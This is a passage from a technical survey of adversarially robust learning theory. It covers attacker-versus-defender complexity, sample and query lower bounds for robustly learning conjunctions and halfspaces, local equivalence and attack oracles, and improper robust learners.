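Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the attacker's problem with the defender's for ReLU networks. The attacker needs to find only one alteration to a given input that changes the network's output, and this problem is NP-complete. The defender must find parameters for which no alteration changes the output, and this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a single input. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would have no efficient algorithm even if every NP problem could be solved in one step. The defender's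 problem restricts which parameters are allowed, since otherwise setting all the weights to zero would make the network constant and therefore robust.

These are worst-case results, and the attacker's problem can be much easier in practice. Marro and Lombardi combined seven heuristic attacks and compared the results with exact solutions on small networks that classify digits and CIFAR-10 images. The combination overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2% to 5% on average. Robust training might also be easier in practice, but Marro and Lombardi expect it to remain harder than attacking, because logical formulas with the same "some choice works against every reply" structure are much harder for existing solvers than ordinary satisfiability problems.

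## Robust learning with label queries

In the tasks of the previous section, a modest number of examples determined a robust classifier, but the learner could not find it in a reasonable time. A learner can also fail because it has too few labels. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, which applies from here on, the hypothesis must match the target at every point the attacker can reach, and the sample may contain no information about most of those points. Label queries can supply the missing labels, but even for conjunctions the learner may need exponentially many.

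### One flipped bit

If D produces only inputs whose first two bits are equal, no sample can distinguish the targets x₁ and x₂, although flipping one bit gives an input on which they differ. Gourdeau and colleagues proved more generally in 2019 that if the attacker can flip one bit, only trivial classes are robustly learnable from random examples on every distribution. A trivial class has either one concept or two that differ on every input, such as the constants 0 and 1.

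The proof uses two concepts that agree on some input and disagree on another. Every non-trivial class contains such a pair. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, at some step we move from a point z where the concepts agree to a point where they disagree. If D always produces z, all examples look the same for both targets, but the attacker can flip one bit to reach the point of disagreement. As with x₁ and x₂, the learner's robust risk is therefore at least 1/2 for one of the targets, however large the sample.

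Gourdeau gives a version of the proof in which D can produce every input, so the result does not depend on inputs with probability zero. Suppose the targets are again x₁ and x₂, each of the first two bits is 1 with probability 0.0001, and the other bits are fair coin tosses. A sample of 1,000 examples then has an 82% chance of containing no input on which the targets differ. Almost every test input begins with 00, one bit flip away from an input on which they do differ, so the learner's robust risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least 0.41. In the proof, the probability of a 1 in each of the first two bits shrinks as n grows, so no polynomial number of examples is enough.

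Label queries can overcome this problem when the budget ρ is small. For each training example, the learner can request the label of every other point in the ball, then look for a concept that fits all the labels. For conjunctions, the deletion algorithm finds such a concept quickly. The calculation for finite classes still applies, with robust risk in place of ordinary error, so about 2,290 examples are enough for n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. With ρ = 1, each example requires 100 queries, for a total of about 229,000. The total rises to about 12 million with ρ = 2 and about 180 billion with ρ = 5.

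For some classes, no learner can do much better than this search. Suppose the target is a password function, D always produces the same input x, and the password lies somewhere in the ball around x. Each query tests one string, and the ball contains at least (n/ρ)^ρ strings. Gourdeau concludes that if ρ grows with n, however slowly, no learner can robustly learn password functions on every distribution with polynomially many label queries. If the learner can make only local queries and the attacker can reach farther than the learner, the password may be a string the learner can't query, and then no number of queries is enough.

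### Smooth distributions and the log n threshold

These impossibility proofs rely on distributions that make some bits or whole inputs almost predictable. A distribution is α-log-Lipschitz if flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a factor of α. This is the local smoothness condition that made nearby queries useful in ordinary learning. The uniform distribution satisfies it with α = 1, and other distributions with independent bits satisfy it with a larger α if no bit is nearly constant. The condition rules out a bit that always copies another. Gourdeau argues that this is reasonable, since an input on which the two bits differ may not be meaningful to classify.

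On these distributions, random examples alone are enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly against about log n flips. The learner runs the usual deletion algorithm, and the analysis treats short and long targets separately:

- A short target is true often enough for the sample to contain many positive examples. These remove every extra variable, so the learner recovers the target exactly.
- A long target is so rarely true, or nearly true, that the attacker can seldom reach an input that satisfies it. The hypothesis never accepts an input that the target rejects, so the attacker must reach such an input to cause an error.

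Suppose inputs are uniform, with n = 1,000, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and ρ = 5. If the target has 18 or more variables, a random input has at most a 4.8% chance of being within five flips of satisfying it. If the target has 17 or fewer, about three million examples identify it exactly. With ρ = 10, which is about log₂ n, the threshold rises from 18 to 30 variables and the learner needs about 12 billion examples. The number of examples is polynomial in n when ρ is a fixed multiple of log n, but it is already impractical for ten flips.

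Gourdeau calls log n the robustness threshold of the class because a learner can succeed with polynomially many examples when the budget is of order log n, but not when the budget grows faster.

Decision lists have the same threshold. A k-decision list is a chain of rules, each saying "if this conjunction of at most k literals is true, output this label; otherwise go on to the next rule". Gourdeau shows that an ordinary learner for these lists becomes robust if it is run with a much smaller target for ordinary error. The inputs on which two lists differ form a union of sets, each defined by an AND of clauses with at most k literals. If many of the clauses have no variables in common, a random input violates a substantial fraction of them, and the attacker must flip a different variable to satisfy each one. Otherwise, every clause contains at least one of a few variables. Each way of fixing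 those variables leaves clauses with at most k − 1 literals, and the argument repeats.

The resulting bound is polynomial for each fixed k, but for k = 3 and uniform inputs, the exponent of n is of order 400 million, or about 100 if the lists contain no negations, ignoring constants in both cases. Gourdeau proves a similar relation between the two kinds of error for decision trees. If the target and the learned tree are both small, and the learned tree's ordinary error is small enough, the learned tree withstands log n flips, whether or not the learner used queries.

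Parity functions have no such limit. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that outputs a parity with error below 1/2 under the uniform distribution has found the target. Its hypothesis is therefore correct after any number of bit flips. A learner can also exactly identify a majority vote over an unknown set of bits from about n log n uniformly random examples. Long conjunctions are harder to learn robustly because many of them agree on almost all random inputs.

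### What √n flips can do to a small error

An attacker who can flip enough input bits can exploit even a small error in a hypothesis. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), Diochnos and colleagues showed that, for monotone conjunctions under uniform inputs, flipping O(√n) of the n input bits can raise the error from 0.01 to 1/2.

The reason is geometric and applies to any hypothesis and target. The error region is the set of inputs on which the two differ, and the attacker succeeds on every input within ρ flips of it. By the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings, no region of a given size expands more slowly than the one made up of the strings with the fewest 1s. With n = 10,000, the 1% of strings with the fewest 1s have at most about 4,883, while half of all strings have at most 5,000. About 117 flips, or 1.2% of the input, therefore turn any error of 1% into a robust risk of about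 1/2 or more. The number of flips needed grows as √n because the count of 1s in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2.

This result applies to a classifier with a given error, but more data might reduce that error. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses the same expansion to give a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs. If n = 10,000 and the attacker can flip 500 bits, an error region with probability as small as 2 × 10^(−22) expands to cover at least half of all inputs. If two concepts in the class differ on only about 2 × 10^(−22) of inputs, a learner needs more than 10^21 examples to have a good chance of telling them apart.

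Diochnos and colleagues prove that learners for such classes, which include halfspaces, need exponentially many examples if they must withstand every budget that grows more slowly than n. Their theorem covers many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian ones. It is consistent with the result for parities because no two parities are nearly equal, so the learner can reduce its error to exactly zero.

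For conjunctions, the attacker needs far fewer than √n flips, as the next argument shows. For n = 10,000, √n is 100 and log₂ n is about 13.

### Two conjunctions that queries cannot separate

Assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and the attacker can flip ρ bits, where ρ is at least 2 and at most n/4. Consider first a learner that has only random examples and must choose between two monotone conjunctions on separate sets of 2ρ variables. Each conjunction is true on a fraction 4^(−ρ) of inputs. When ρ = 10, a sample of 363,000 examples has about an even chance of containing only inputs on which both are false, and such a sample does not help the learner choose between them.

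The learner could distinguish these two targets with a single label query, by setting every variable of the first conjunction to 1 and every variable of the second to 0. To prevent this, Gourdeau and colleagues allow negated variables in their 2022 proof, so that the learner no longer has the information to choose such an input.

The construction uses two disjoint sets of 2ρ variables each. A conjunction on either set includes all 2ρ of its variables, each plain or negated, so only one setting of those variables satisfies it, like a password of 2ρ bits. Each set has 2^(2ρ) such conjunctions, which gives 2^(4ρ) pairs with one conjunction from each set. The target is chosen by drawing a pair at random and then tossing a coin to select one of its two conjunctions.

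Suppose every label so far has been 0. An input satisfies exactly one of the possible conjunctions on the first set, the one whose pattern of negations matches the input's bits, and exactly one on the second set. A label of 0 therefore eliminates only pairs that contain one of these two conjunctions, which is at most 2 · 2^(2ρ) = 2^(2ρ+1) pairs. After 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, the learner has received 3 · 2^(ρ−1) labels, and these have eliminated at most 3 · 2^(3ρ) pairs. The fraction that survives is at least

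1 − 3 · 2^(3ρ)/2^(4ρ) = 1 − 3/2^ρ.

If the chosen pair is among the survivors, the learner has seen only 0s and would have seen the same 0s if the other member were the target. Adapting its queries to earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all 0.

### Why the surviving pair disagrees

The two conjunctions in a surviving pair are both 0 on almost every random input, so they rarely disagree on one. But a random input satisfies about half of the 2ρ literals in each conjunction. The attacker can often make one conjunction true by flipping the bits for its unsatisfied literals, about ρ of them. The other conjunction uses different variables, so these flips do not affect its value, and the two now disagree. With ρ = 2, for example, suppose the conjunctions are x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₄ and x₅ ∧ ¬x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈, and the input is 0101 0010. The input satisfies every literal in the first conjunction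 except x₁. Flipping the first bit makes that conjunction true, while the second stays 0 because x₅ is 0.

Gourdeau and colleagues show that the attacker can reach a disagreement from at least 15/32 of all inputs, but the exact figure is higher. Let p be the probability, slightly more than 1/2, that a random input satisfies at least ρ of the 2ρ literals in a given conjunction. The attacker succeeds if this holds for either conjunction, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 83% for ρ = 10. Any hypothesis is wrong for one of the two targets at a point of disagreement, so its robust risk, averaged over the two targets, is at least half this probability.

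| Flips ρ | Possible pairs | Random examples | Label queries | Pairs that survive (at least) | Learner's average robust risk (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 4 | 2 | 25% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1,024 | 512 | 99.7% | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 99.9997% | 0.40 |

For larger ρ, nearly all pairs survive, so the learner could receive many more labels and still fail. By the same count, at least a quarter of the pairs survive after (3/8) · 4^ρ labels, from any mixture of examples and queries. That is 393,216 labels for ρ = 10 and about 4 × 10^11 for ρ = 20.

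### What the bound covers

The count does not depend on the distance between a query and the training examples, so the bound holds for every query radius, including unrestricted label queries. The limits on local queries in ordinary learning, by contrast, disappear once the learner can query any input.

The limit is on the number of labels, so it applies even to a learner with unlimited computing time between queries. It needs no cryptographic assumption and applies to hypotheses of any form. It also holds for every class that contains conjunctions, such as decision lists and halfspaces.

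Queries help once the learner has a positive example. It can flip each bit in turn, and the label changes exactly when that bit belongs to the target, so n queries at distance 1 identify the conjunction. The hard part is finding a positive example. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 10, with the same ε and δ as before, a learner can draw about 2.5 billion examples, use 1,000 queries if one of them is positive, and output the constant 0 otherwise. This is about a fifth of the 12 billion examples calculated earlier for learning without queries, but the number still grows exponentially with ρ. Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the robustness threshold of conjunctions under uniform inputs remains of order log n.

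As with the password functions, the theorem shows that errors exist within the attacker's reach, but it does not show that an attacker who does not know the target could find them.

### Monotone conjunctions, halfspaces and other classes

The lower bound does not extend to monotone conjunctions, because each set of variables defines only one monotone conjunction. With unrestricted queries, a learner can identify a monotone conjunction exactly from n labels, starting from the all-ones string. That string is about n/2 flips away from a typical random example, so a learner that can query only near its examples cannot use this method. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether such a learner needs a number of queries exponential in ρ.

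The tolerance of linear classifiers, or halfspaces, is also unsettled. Halfspaces include conjunctions, so their threshold under uniform inputs can be at most of order log n, with or without label queries. Gourdeau's 2023 thesis left open whether a learner can achieve log n for all halfspaces, and suggested log n as the answer for log-Lipschitz distributions. Some halfspaces are much easier. A learner can identify a halfspace exactly from uniform examples if every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the classifier returns the sign of the weighted sum of ±1 inputs, with no added constant. A conjunction also has equal-sized weights, but it needs an added constant so large that the classifier almost always outputs 0.

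Gourdeau also asks whether every learner that needs only polynomially many examples in the ordinary sense is automatically robust to log n flips under uniform inputs. Hamming codes show that the answer is no for arbitrary classes. The Hamming code on 127 bits contains one string in 128, and every other string is one flip away from a member. Suppose an input of 1,270 bits is divided into ten blocks, and the concept K is 1 when all ten blocks belong to the code. K is 1 on fewer than one input in 10^21, but at most ten flips, about log₂ n, can turn any input into one of these.

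Now let the class contain only K and the constant 0. An ordinary learner can output the constant 0 without seeing any data. A robust learner has to determine which of the two is the target, which takes about 10^21 random examples. With label queries, it needs only one query, on the all-zeros string, which belongs to the code in every block. Label queries can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed when an informative string is known in advance, but for conjunctions with negations the learner has to search for one.

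## Robust learning with counterexample queries

When the target is a long conjunction, a learner with label queries uses nearly all of them to look for one input that the target accepts. A single counterexample can supply such an input. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore gave the learner a local equivalence query, again for the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness. The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training example x. The oracle answers "yes" if h agrees with the target on every input within distance λ of x, and otherwise returns an input in that ball on which they differ.

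On n-bit strings, the query with λ = n covers the whole input space, so it is Angluin's ordinary equivalence query. With λ = ρ, the oracle answers "yes" exactly when an attacker who starts from x cannot reach an error, so the answer gives the robust loss of h at x. A learner with label queries could compute this loss only by checking every point in the ball of radius ρ around x, which takes about 79 million labels for n = 100 and ρ = 5.

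### A radius one flip too short

Suppose the attacker can flip three bits but the oracle checks only two flips, so ρ = 3 and λ = 2. Let D produce only the all-zeros string, and let a coin toss decide whether the target is x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ or x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄. Every string within two flips of the all-zeros string has at most two 1s, so both targets label it 0. For either target, the oracle answers "yes" if the learner's hypothesis is 0 throughout this ball, and can return the same counterexample if it is not. The answers from such an oracle don't depend on the target, so no number of queries helps the learner identify it.

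The attacker can flip the first three bits to reach 1110…0, where the first target is 1 and the second is 0. Therefore, as with the targets x₁ and x₂ earlier, the learner's robust risk averaged over these two targets is at least 1/2.

The same argument works for every λ < ρ with the conjunctions x₁ ∧ … ∧ x_ρ and x₁ ∧ … ∧ x_(ρ+1). Both are 0 on all strings with fewer than ρ ones, but they differ on the string of ρ ones followed by zeros. Therefore, no algorithm can robustly learn monotone conjunctions, or any class that contains them, on every distribution when λ < ρ. More examples, queries or computing time cannot help, because neither the sample nor the query answers show which conjunction is the target.

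The result extends to any class in which two concepts agree throughout some ball of radius λ but disagree elsewhere. As in the proof for random examples, we can move the centre of the ball one bit at a time until the nearest disagreement is exactly λ + 1 flips away, which is within the attacker's range but outside the oracle's. The result does not apply to parity functions, because two different parities disagree within one flip of every input. Gourdeau shows that queries with radius 1 identify a parity after at most n counterexamples.

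Learning is still possible with a radius larger than ρ, but it can take more queries. In one of Gourdeau's examples, the target is a single unknown bit xᵢ, D again produces only the all-zeros string, and the attacker can flip one bit. If the learner submits the constant 0 with radius 1, the only possible counterexample is the string whose single 1 is in position i, which reveals the target. With radius n, the oracle can choose counterexamples that rule out at most about half of the remaining candidates. For n = 1,024, the learner needs one query with radius 1 and at least ten with radius n.

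### What the learner can do at the right radius

When λ = ρ, the learner can draw m examples and look for a hypothesis that gets a "yes" on all of them. The calculation for finite classes then bounds the hypothesis's robust risk on new inputs, for every distribution.

The learner can find the hypothesis by running the best online algorithm and treating each counterexample as a mistake. It then sees at most L counterexamples, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Between counterexamples, it may have to check all m examples again, because a new hypothesis can fail where the old one passed. The total is therefore at most m · L queries.

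For password functions, L is 1. The learner submits the constant function 0 at each training example, and any counterexample is the password. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 examples are enough for every n and every ρ, as in ordinary learning. The learner makes at most one query per example.

The bound m · L limits the number of oracle calls, but not the computing time, and the best online algorithm may be too slow to run. For conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this problem and the repeated checks by using the deletion algorithm, whose counterexamples are all inputs that the target accepts.

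Take n = 4, ρ = 2 and the target x₁ ∧ x₂, and suppose the training examples are 0000 and 0101, both with label 0:

1. The learner starts with all eight literals, a hypothesis that rejects everything, and submits it at 0000. The oracle returns 1100, the only string within two flips that the target accepts. The learner keeps x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄.
2. It submits this at 0000 and gets a "yes". The two extra literals matter only for strings that the attacker cannot reach from 0000.
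3. It submits the same hypothesis at 0101. The oracle returns 1101, and the learner deletes ¬x₄.
4. It tries again at 0101. The oracle returns 1111, which is also two flips away, and the learner deletes ¬x₃. One more query confirms x₁ ∧ x₂.

The learner does not have to return to 0000. Deleting a literal makes the hypothesis accept more inputs, but never one that the target rejects, so it cannot create a new error. Each of the m examples therefore needs only one "yes", and the learner deletes at least one of the 2n literals after each counterexample, so it makes at most m + 2n queries.

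For n = 100, with the same ε and δ, this is 2,290 examples and at most 2,490 queries. The general bound would be at least 229,000 queries, since the Littlestone dimension of conjunctions is at least their VC dimension, n. Neither number depends on ρ, whereas the amount of data needed with label queries grows exponentially in ρ.

The term 2n cannot shrink by more than a constant factor. Gourdeau proves that, on some distribution D, the learner needs at least (d − 1)/2 queries in expectation, where d is a restricted Littlestone dimension that counts only mistakes an adversary can force within distance ρ of a single input. In the proof, D always produces that input, and the target is chosen so that the learner's prediction at each later step has an even chance of being wrong. For conjunctions and ρ ≥ 2, d is at least n, so with 100 bits the learner needs at least about 50 queries on average.

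### Linear classifiers on bits

For linear classifiers, or halfspaces, Gourdeau and colleagues use Winnow, an online algorithm that Nick Littlestone published in 1988. Winnow keeps a positive weight for every input bit. When it wrongly rejects an input, it multiplies the weights of that input's 1 bits by a constant, and when it wrongly accepts an input, it divides the weights of that input's 1 bits by the constant. To allow for negative weights in the target, the learner adds the negation of each bit as an extra bit.

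Suppose the target has integer weights, and the absolute values of its weights and constant term add up to at most W. Winnow then makes on the order of W² log n mistakes, so the learner needs on the order of m · W² log n queries. For W = 10 and n = 1,000, this is about 700 mistakes, ignoring constants. Increasing the number of inputs, n, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles the number of mistakes.

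Larger weights raise Winnow's mistake bound. A conjunction of 50 literals on 100 bits is a halfspace with W of about 100, so the bound allows roughly 46,000 mistakes, while the deletion algorithm needs at most 101 counterexamples. Winnow also has to recheck earlier training examples, because its weights can move in either direction and correcting an error on one example can cause an error on another.

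### Real-valued inputs and limited precision

If the inputs are real numbers, a reasonably sized sample can be enough even when the number of queries is unbounded. Gourdeau and colleagues show that on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for halfspaces in n dimensions and an attacker limited by Euclidean distance, provided the learner finds a halfspace with no robust errors on the sample. They express the condition that two halfspaces disagree somewhere in a ball as a formula of polynomial inequalities, and use a known theorem that bounds the VC dimension of such formulas.

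The hard part is finding that halfspace. The ball around a training example contains a line segment, and halfspaces act as thresholds on that segment. Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension because an adversary can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds. Gourdeau proves that, for some distribution, every robust learner for halfspaces needs an infinite expected number of queries.

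This argument relies on counterexamples of unlimited precision, since each halving requires one more binary digit. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore consider an attacker of precision τ. This attacker can use an altered input z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies inside the ball of perturbations the attacker is allowed. The hypothesis and target must also each be constant on the smaller ball and disagree there. Errors in regions too thin to contain such a ball no longer count.

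For thresholds between 0 and B, the adversary can then force at most log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down, because an interval shorter than 2τ has no room for another counterexample. With B = 1, the limit is 5 mistakes for τ = 0.01 and 18 for τ = 0.000001.

For halfspaces, the learner can use the Perceptron, which adds each counterexample with label 1 to its weight vector and subtracts each one with label 0. Suppose the target's boundary passes through the origin and all counterexamples have length at most B. The target is constant within distance τ of a counterexample, so each counterexample lies at least τ from the boundary. Each update therefore increases the weight vector's component perpendicular to the boundary by at least τ. It increases the squared length of the weight vector by at most B², because the old weights misclassified the counterexample. After M updates, the component is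 at least Mτ and the length is at most B√M. The component cannot exceed the length, so M ≤ B²/τ².

So the learner needs at most m · B²/τ² queries. With B = 1 and τ = 0.01, the Perceptron can make up to 10,000 mistakes, compared with 5 for thresholds. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.05, the sample has about 20,000 examples, so the bound is 200 million queries, ignoring constants. Increasing the precision tenfold multiplies the bound by 100.

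Limited precision can also make the problem trivial. For example, a parity function on bit strings is not constant on any ball of radius 1, so an attacker with τ = 1 has no valid counterexamples, and robust learning reduces to ordinary learning. The definition is useful only for targets whose label is constant over regions that are wide compared with τ.

### Counterexamples drawn from the data

In all these bounds, the oracle can pick the least helpful counterexample. A random one can be much more informative. Suppose the target is a threshold, D is a continuous distribution, and each counterexample is a random draw from D among the inputs that the hypothesis gets wrong. These inputs lie between the learner's threshold and the true one. If the learner moves its threshold to the counterexample, the probability of error falls by half on average. After 11 counterexamples, the error is below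 5% with 99% confidence, whereas a learner with random examples uses 93 for the same guarantee. An adversary could return inputs just beside the learner's threshold, so that this learner makes almost no progress.

*Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) extends this kind of speed-up to every class of finite VC dimension d. In ordinary PAC learning, the number of examples grows as d/ε. With random counterexamples, the paper's learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε) queries to reach error ε, even when D is unknown. This is ordinary error, measured without an attacker.

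The idea is to halve the error repeatedly. If the current hypothesis has error η, about d counterexamples are enough to train a second hypothesis that is right on at least half of the region where the first is wrong. A classifier that used the second hypothesis in that region and the first everywhere else would have error at most η/2. But the learner doesn't know where the region is. (If it did, it could simply reverse its predictions there.)

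Głuch and Urbanke therefore combine the hypotheses by a vote, which creates two new problems. First, adding a hypothesis trained only on errors may make the vote misclassify inputs that it currently classifies correctly. To prevent this, the learner also submits versions of the current classifier with the predictions reversed wherever the vote has a particular margin. The oracle then returns inputs from those regions that the unreversed classifier labels correctly, and the learner adds them to the training set. Second, the vote could favor a wrong answer by a growing margin, so the learner caps the size of the vote.

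If we ignore constants, the new bound is lower than the old one only when the error ε is below about 4 × 10^(−16). At ε = 0.001, the new bound's factor of log⁹(1/ε) is about a billion, while the old bound's factor of 1/ε is 1,000. Głuch and Urbanke believe that the true number is on the order of d · log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.001 would replace the factor of 1,000 with a factor of about 10.

Finding counterexamples can also take the oracle a lot of work. If it draws labelled inputs from D until the hypothesis gets one wrong, it needs about 1,000 draws per counterexample once the error is 0.1%. The theorem therefore reduces the number of queries, but the oracle still has to find rare errors.

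### When an adversary picks them

The logarithmic bound fails if an adversary picks the counterexamples, because the adversary can return errors that are very unlikely under D and leave the common ones uncorrected. Głuch and Urbanke prove a weaker result for this case. Their learner sends classifiers to an attacker over multiple rounds, and the number of rounds is on the order of d times a power of log(1/ε). With probability at least 2/3, either the learner ends with a classifier of error at most ε, or in some round the attacker's inputs did not follow the distribution of natural errors.

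Głuch and Urbanke suggest that this could lead to a defence. If the attacker could not have learned the target to error ε from so few examples, the second outcome must occur, so the learner has produced a classifier whose natural errors this attacker fails to reproduce. But the theorem does not identify which of the submitted classifiers this is, and the attacker could still find a few harmful alterations without reproducing the natural errors. Głuch and Urbanke accept that their result is not a provable defence for real systems.

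The number of queries needed for exact identification depends on whether counterexamples are chosen at random or by an adversary. In *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023) proved that if counterexamples are drawn at random from a known distribution, a proper learner for a finite class of Littlestone dimension L can find the target in at most 2L expected queries. When the target is a password, an adversary always returns the learner's wrong guess. If the counterexample is instead chosen at random with equal weights on all strings, it is the true password half the time, which ends the search.

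The symmetry condition in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* generalises this. A rule for choosing counterexamples is symmetric if swapping the hypothesis and the target would not change its behaviour. When two concepts disagree on an input, at most one of the two possible labels can leave the Littlestone dimension of the remaining concepts unchanged. A symmetric rule chooses inputs in the same way whichever concept is the target, so it cannot avoid reducing the dimension in both cases. The learner can therefore randomise its proposals so that the dimension falls with probability at least 1/2 per query. An attack that always returns the disagreement nearest to a given training example, breaking ties in a fixed order, is symmetric, but one that looks for the least informative disagreement usually is not.

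These guarantees require a finite class. Chase and colleagues give an infinite class of disjoint intervals with L = 1 for which no fixed number of expected queries is enough for every target. If the learner proposes one interval and the target is far smaller, a random counterexample almost always comes from the proposed interval and rules out only that interval.

### Who can answer the query

Gourdeau and colleagues note that an attacker able to find errors near training examples could serve as an imperfect local equivalence oracle, which makes the method a form of adversarial training. The usual form of adversarial training alters x until the classifier's output changes, then trains on the altered input with the original label c(x). This is correct only if the alteration has not changed the true label. If a three has become an eight, the program will treat the classifier's correct answer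 as an error and train it on the wrong label. The perfect attack oracle, an idealised version of this procedure that compares predictions with c(x), suits the constant-in-the-ball risk. The local equivalence query instead compares predictions with c(z), the true label of the altered input z, so someone or something must know that label.

A person could label each candidate, probably more reliably than in Baum and Lang's experiment, because the images stay close to real ones. Stutz, Hein and Schiele instead trained a separate generative model for each class, searched for errors among the images each model could produce, and used that model's class as the label. These labels are only as reliable as the models. Głuch and Urbanke repeated the experiment on small images of clothing and again found that this training gave a lower ordinary error than standard training for most sample sizes. They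 regard this as support for their theorem, but note that such a search need not draw errors in proportion to their probability under D.

Sometimes the target is a program that the learner's owner can run or inspect, so the true label of any altered input is available on demand. For example, Gourdeau and colleagues cite work that uses label and equivalence queries to extract automata from recurrent neural networks, where the network is the target.

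Even with perfect labels, a "yes" answer is hard to give because it must hold for every point in the ball. Random tests can replace an equivalence query in ordinary PAC learning, but they work poorly here because a single bad point in the ball counts as a full error. If one of the 79 million strings within five flips of an example is the password, labeling 1,000 random strings from that ball finds it with a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

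A tester that misses some errors still gives a limited guarantee. Suppose a learner outputs a conjunction on 100 bits, and a fixed search procedure finds no error around any of the 2,290 training examples. By the same calculation as before, we can be 99% confident that the procedure would find an error around at most 5% of new inputs, though a stronger attacker might succeed far more often.

Users of a deployed system can also report errors, but they often flag an output as wrong without giving the right one. With two labels this makes no difference, since the other label must be correct. With k labels, *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* shows that a learner facing a symmetric rule needs at most on the order of L · k · log k queries, and that some classes require this many. With 1,000 categories, k · log k is about 10,000 (using log base 2), so in the worst case it takes thousands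 of reports that only flag an error to match one correction that names the right category.

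## Attack oracles and training oracles

From here on, robust risk means the constant-in-the-ball risk, so an oracle needs only the label y of the original input x. The attacker's options can now form any set U(x) of inputs, not just a ball. This set is called the perturbation set of x, and it could be all small rotations of an image or all images that a person could not tell apart from the original. A hypothesis is robustly correct on the example (x, y) if it returns y on all of U(x). In the realizable case, some concept in the class has robust risk 0.

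The learner now has all the labels it needs, but it may not know what the attacker can do, and it may be unable to find a concept that fits the sample robustly. Theorists have defined an oracle for each problem.

### Attacking and training

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) defined the perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a function g and a labelled example (x, y). The oracle either confirms that g returns y on every input in the perturbation set U(x) or gives the learner an input z in U(x) for which g(z) ≠ y. This helps when nobody can write down the perturbation set explicitly. It also makes threats easy to combine, since a learner that must withstand both rotations and small pixel changes can query a separate attack oracle for each.

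The robust ERM oracle carries out the idealised adversarial training described earlier. In the realizable case, it returns a concept that is robustly correct on the whole sample.

A learner with an attack oracle can simulate a robust ERM oracle if the class has finite Littlestone dimension L. It runs the same online procedure used with local equivalence queries, with successful attacks as the counterexamples, and needs on the order of m · L calls for m examples. This count excludes the computation inside the oracle, and even one robust ERM can be NP-hard to compute, as it is for quadratic classifiers.

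### A class in which every concept has flaws

In ordinary learning, a classifier from the class that fits enough random examples is also accurate on new ones, so a learner can output the result of one ERM call. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that the robust version of this method can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1.

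To defeat a learner with 100 examples, we take 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every concept in the class labels all 300 inputs 1 but has flaws near exactly 100 of them, where a flaw is an altered input that the concept labels 0. The class contains one concept for each choice of the 100 inputs, and no two concepts share a flaw.

This class cannot shatter two inputs. Shattering them would require one concept that labels both 0 and another that labels only the first 0. These two concepts would share a flaw, which no two concepts in this class do.

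Let D be uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs, always with label 1. The concept whose flaws all lie near the other 100 inputs has robust risk 0. A proper learner's sample contains at most 100 of the 200 inputs. The learner can choose a concept with no flaws near those, but the 100 flaws must then lie near inputs outside the sample, and the sample doesn't show which of these D produces. On average, at least 50 of the flaws lie near inputs that D produces, and the attacker succeeds on those inputs. For some choice of the 200 inputs, the learner's expected robust risk is therefore at least 50/200 = 1/4, and with probability at least 1/7 its robust risk exceeds 1/8.

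More examples would solve this problem, but Montasser and colleagues combine such classes, one for each sample size, into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. No proper learner can robustly learn this combined class from any fixed number of examples.

An improper learner can output the constant function 1, which is robustly correct on all 300 inputs. It can even build this function from the flawed concepts by taking a majority vote of any three different ones, because no two of them share a flaw.

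For the concepts in the counterexample to have separate flaws, each of the 300 perturbation sets must contain about 10^81 altered inputs. Montasser cites a result by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour for attackers with at most k alterations per input. In that case, one robust ERM call on the order of d · log k/ε examples is enough, up to further logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. For an attacker who can flip five bits out of 100, log₂ k is only 26.

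### From exponential to linear sample size

The 2019 paper also gave an improper learner for every class of finite VC dimension d. It calls the robust ERM oracle on every small subset of the sample and combines the results by boosting. It needs on the order of d · d*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d* is the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest set of concepts such that, however we divide the set into two groups, some input receives label 1 from every concept in the first group and label 0 from every concept in the second.

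The dual VC dimension can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 10 this is 2,047, and the bound at ε = 0.05 is about 409,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ordinary PAC bound, d/ε, gives 200. The learner also makes about m^d oracle calls, which is 10^30 for d = 10 and a sample of m = 1,000.

This exponential bound was the best known until 2026, although nobody had proved it was necessary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked in 2019 whether the dependence on d could be linear, and in 2022 they conjectured a linear bound on a related measure of complexity.

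In August 2026, Montasser proved that it could. The algorithm combines robust ERM with bagging, a method from 1996 that trains the same procedure on many resampled versions of the data:

1. Choose a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, and keep the first t examples.
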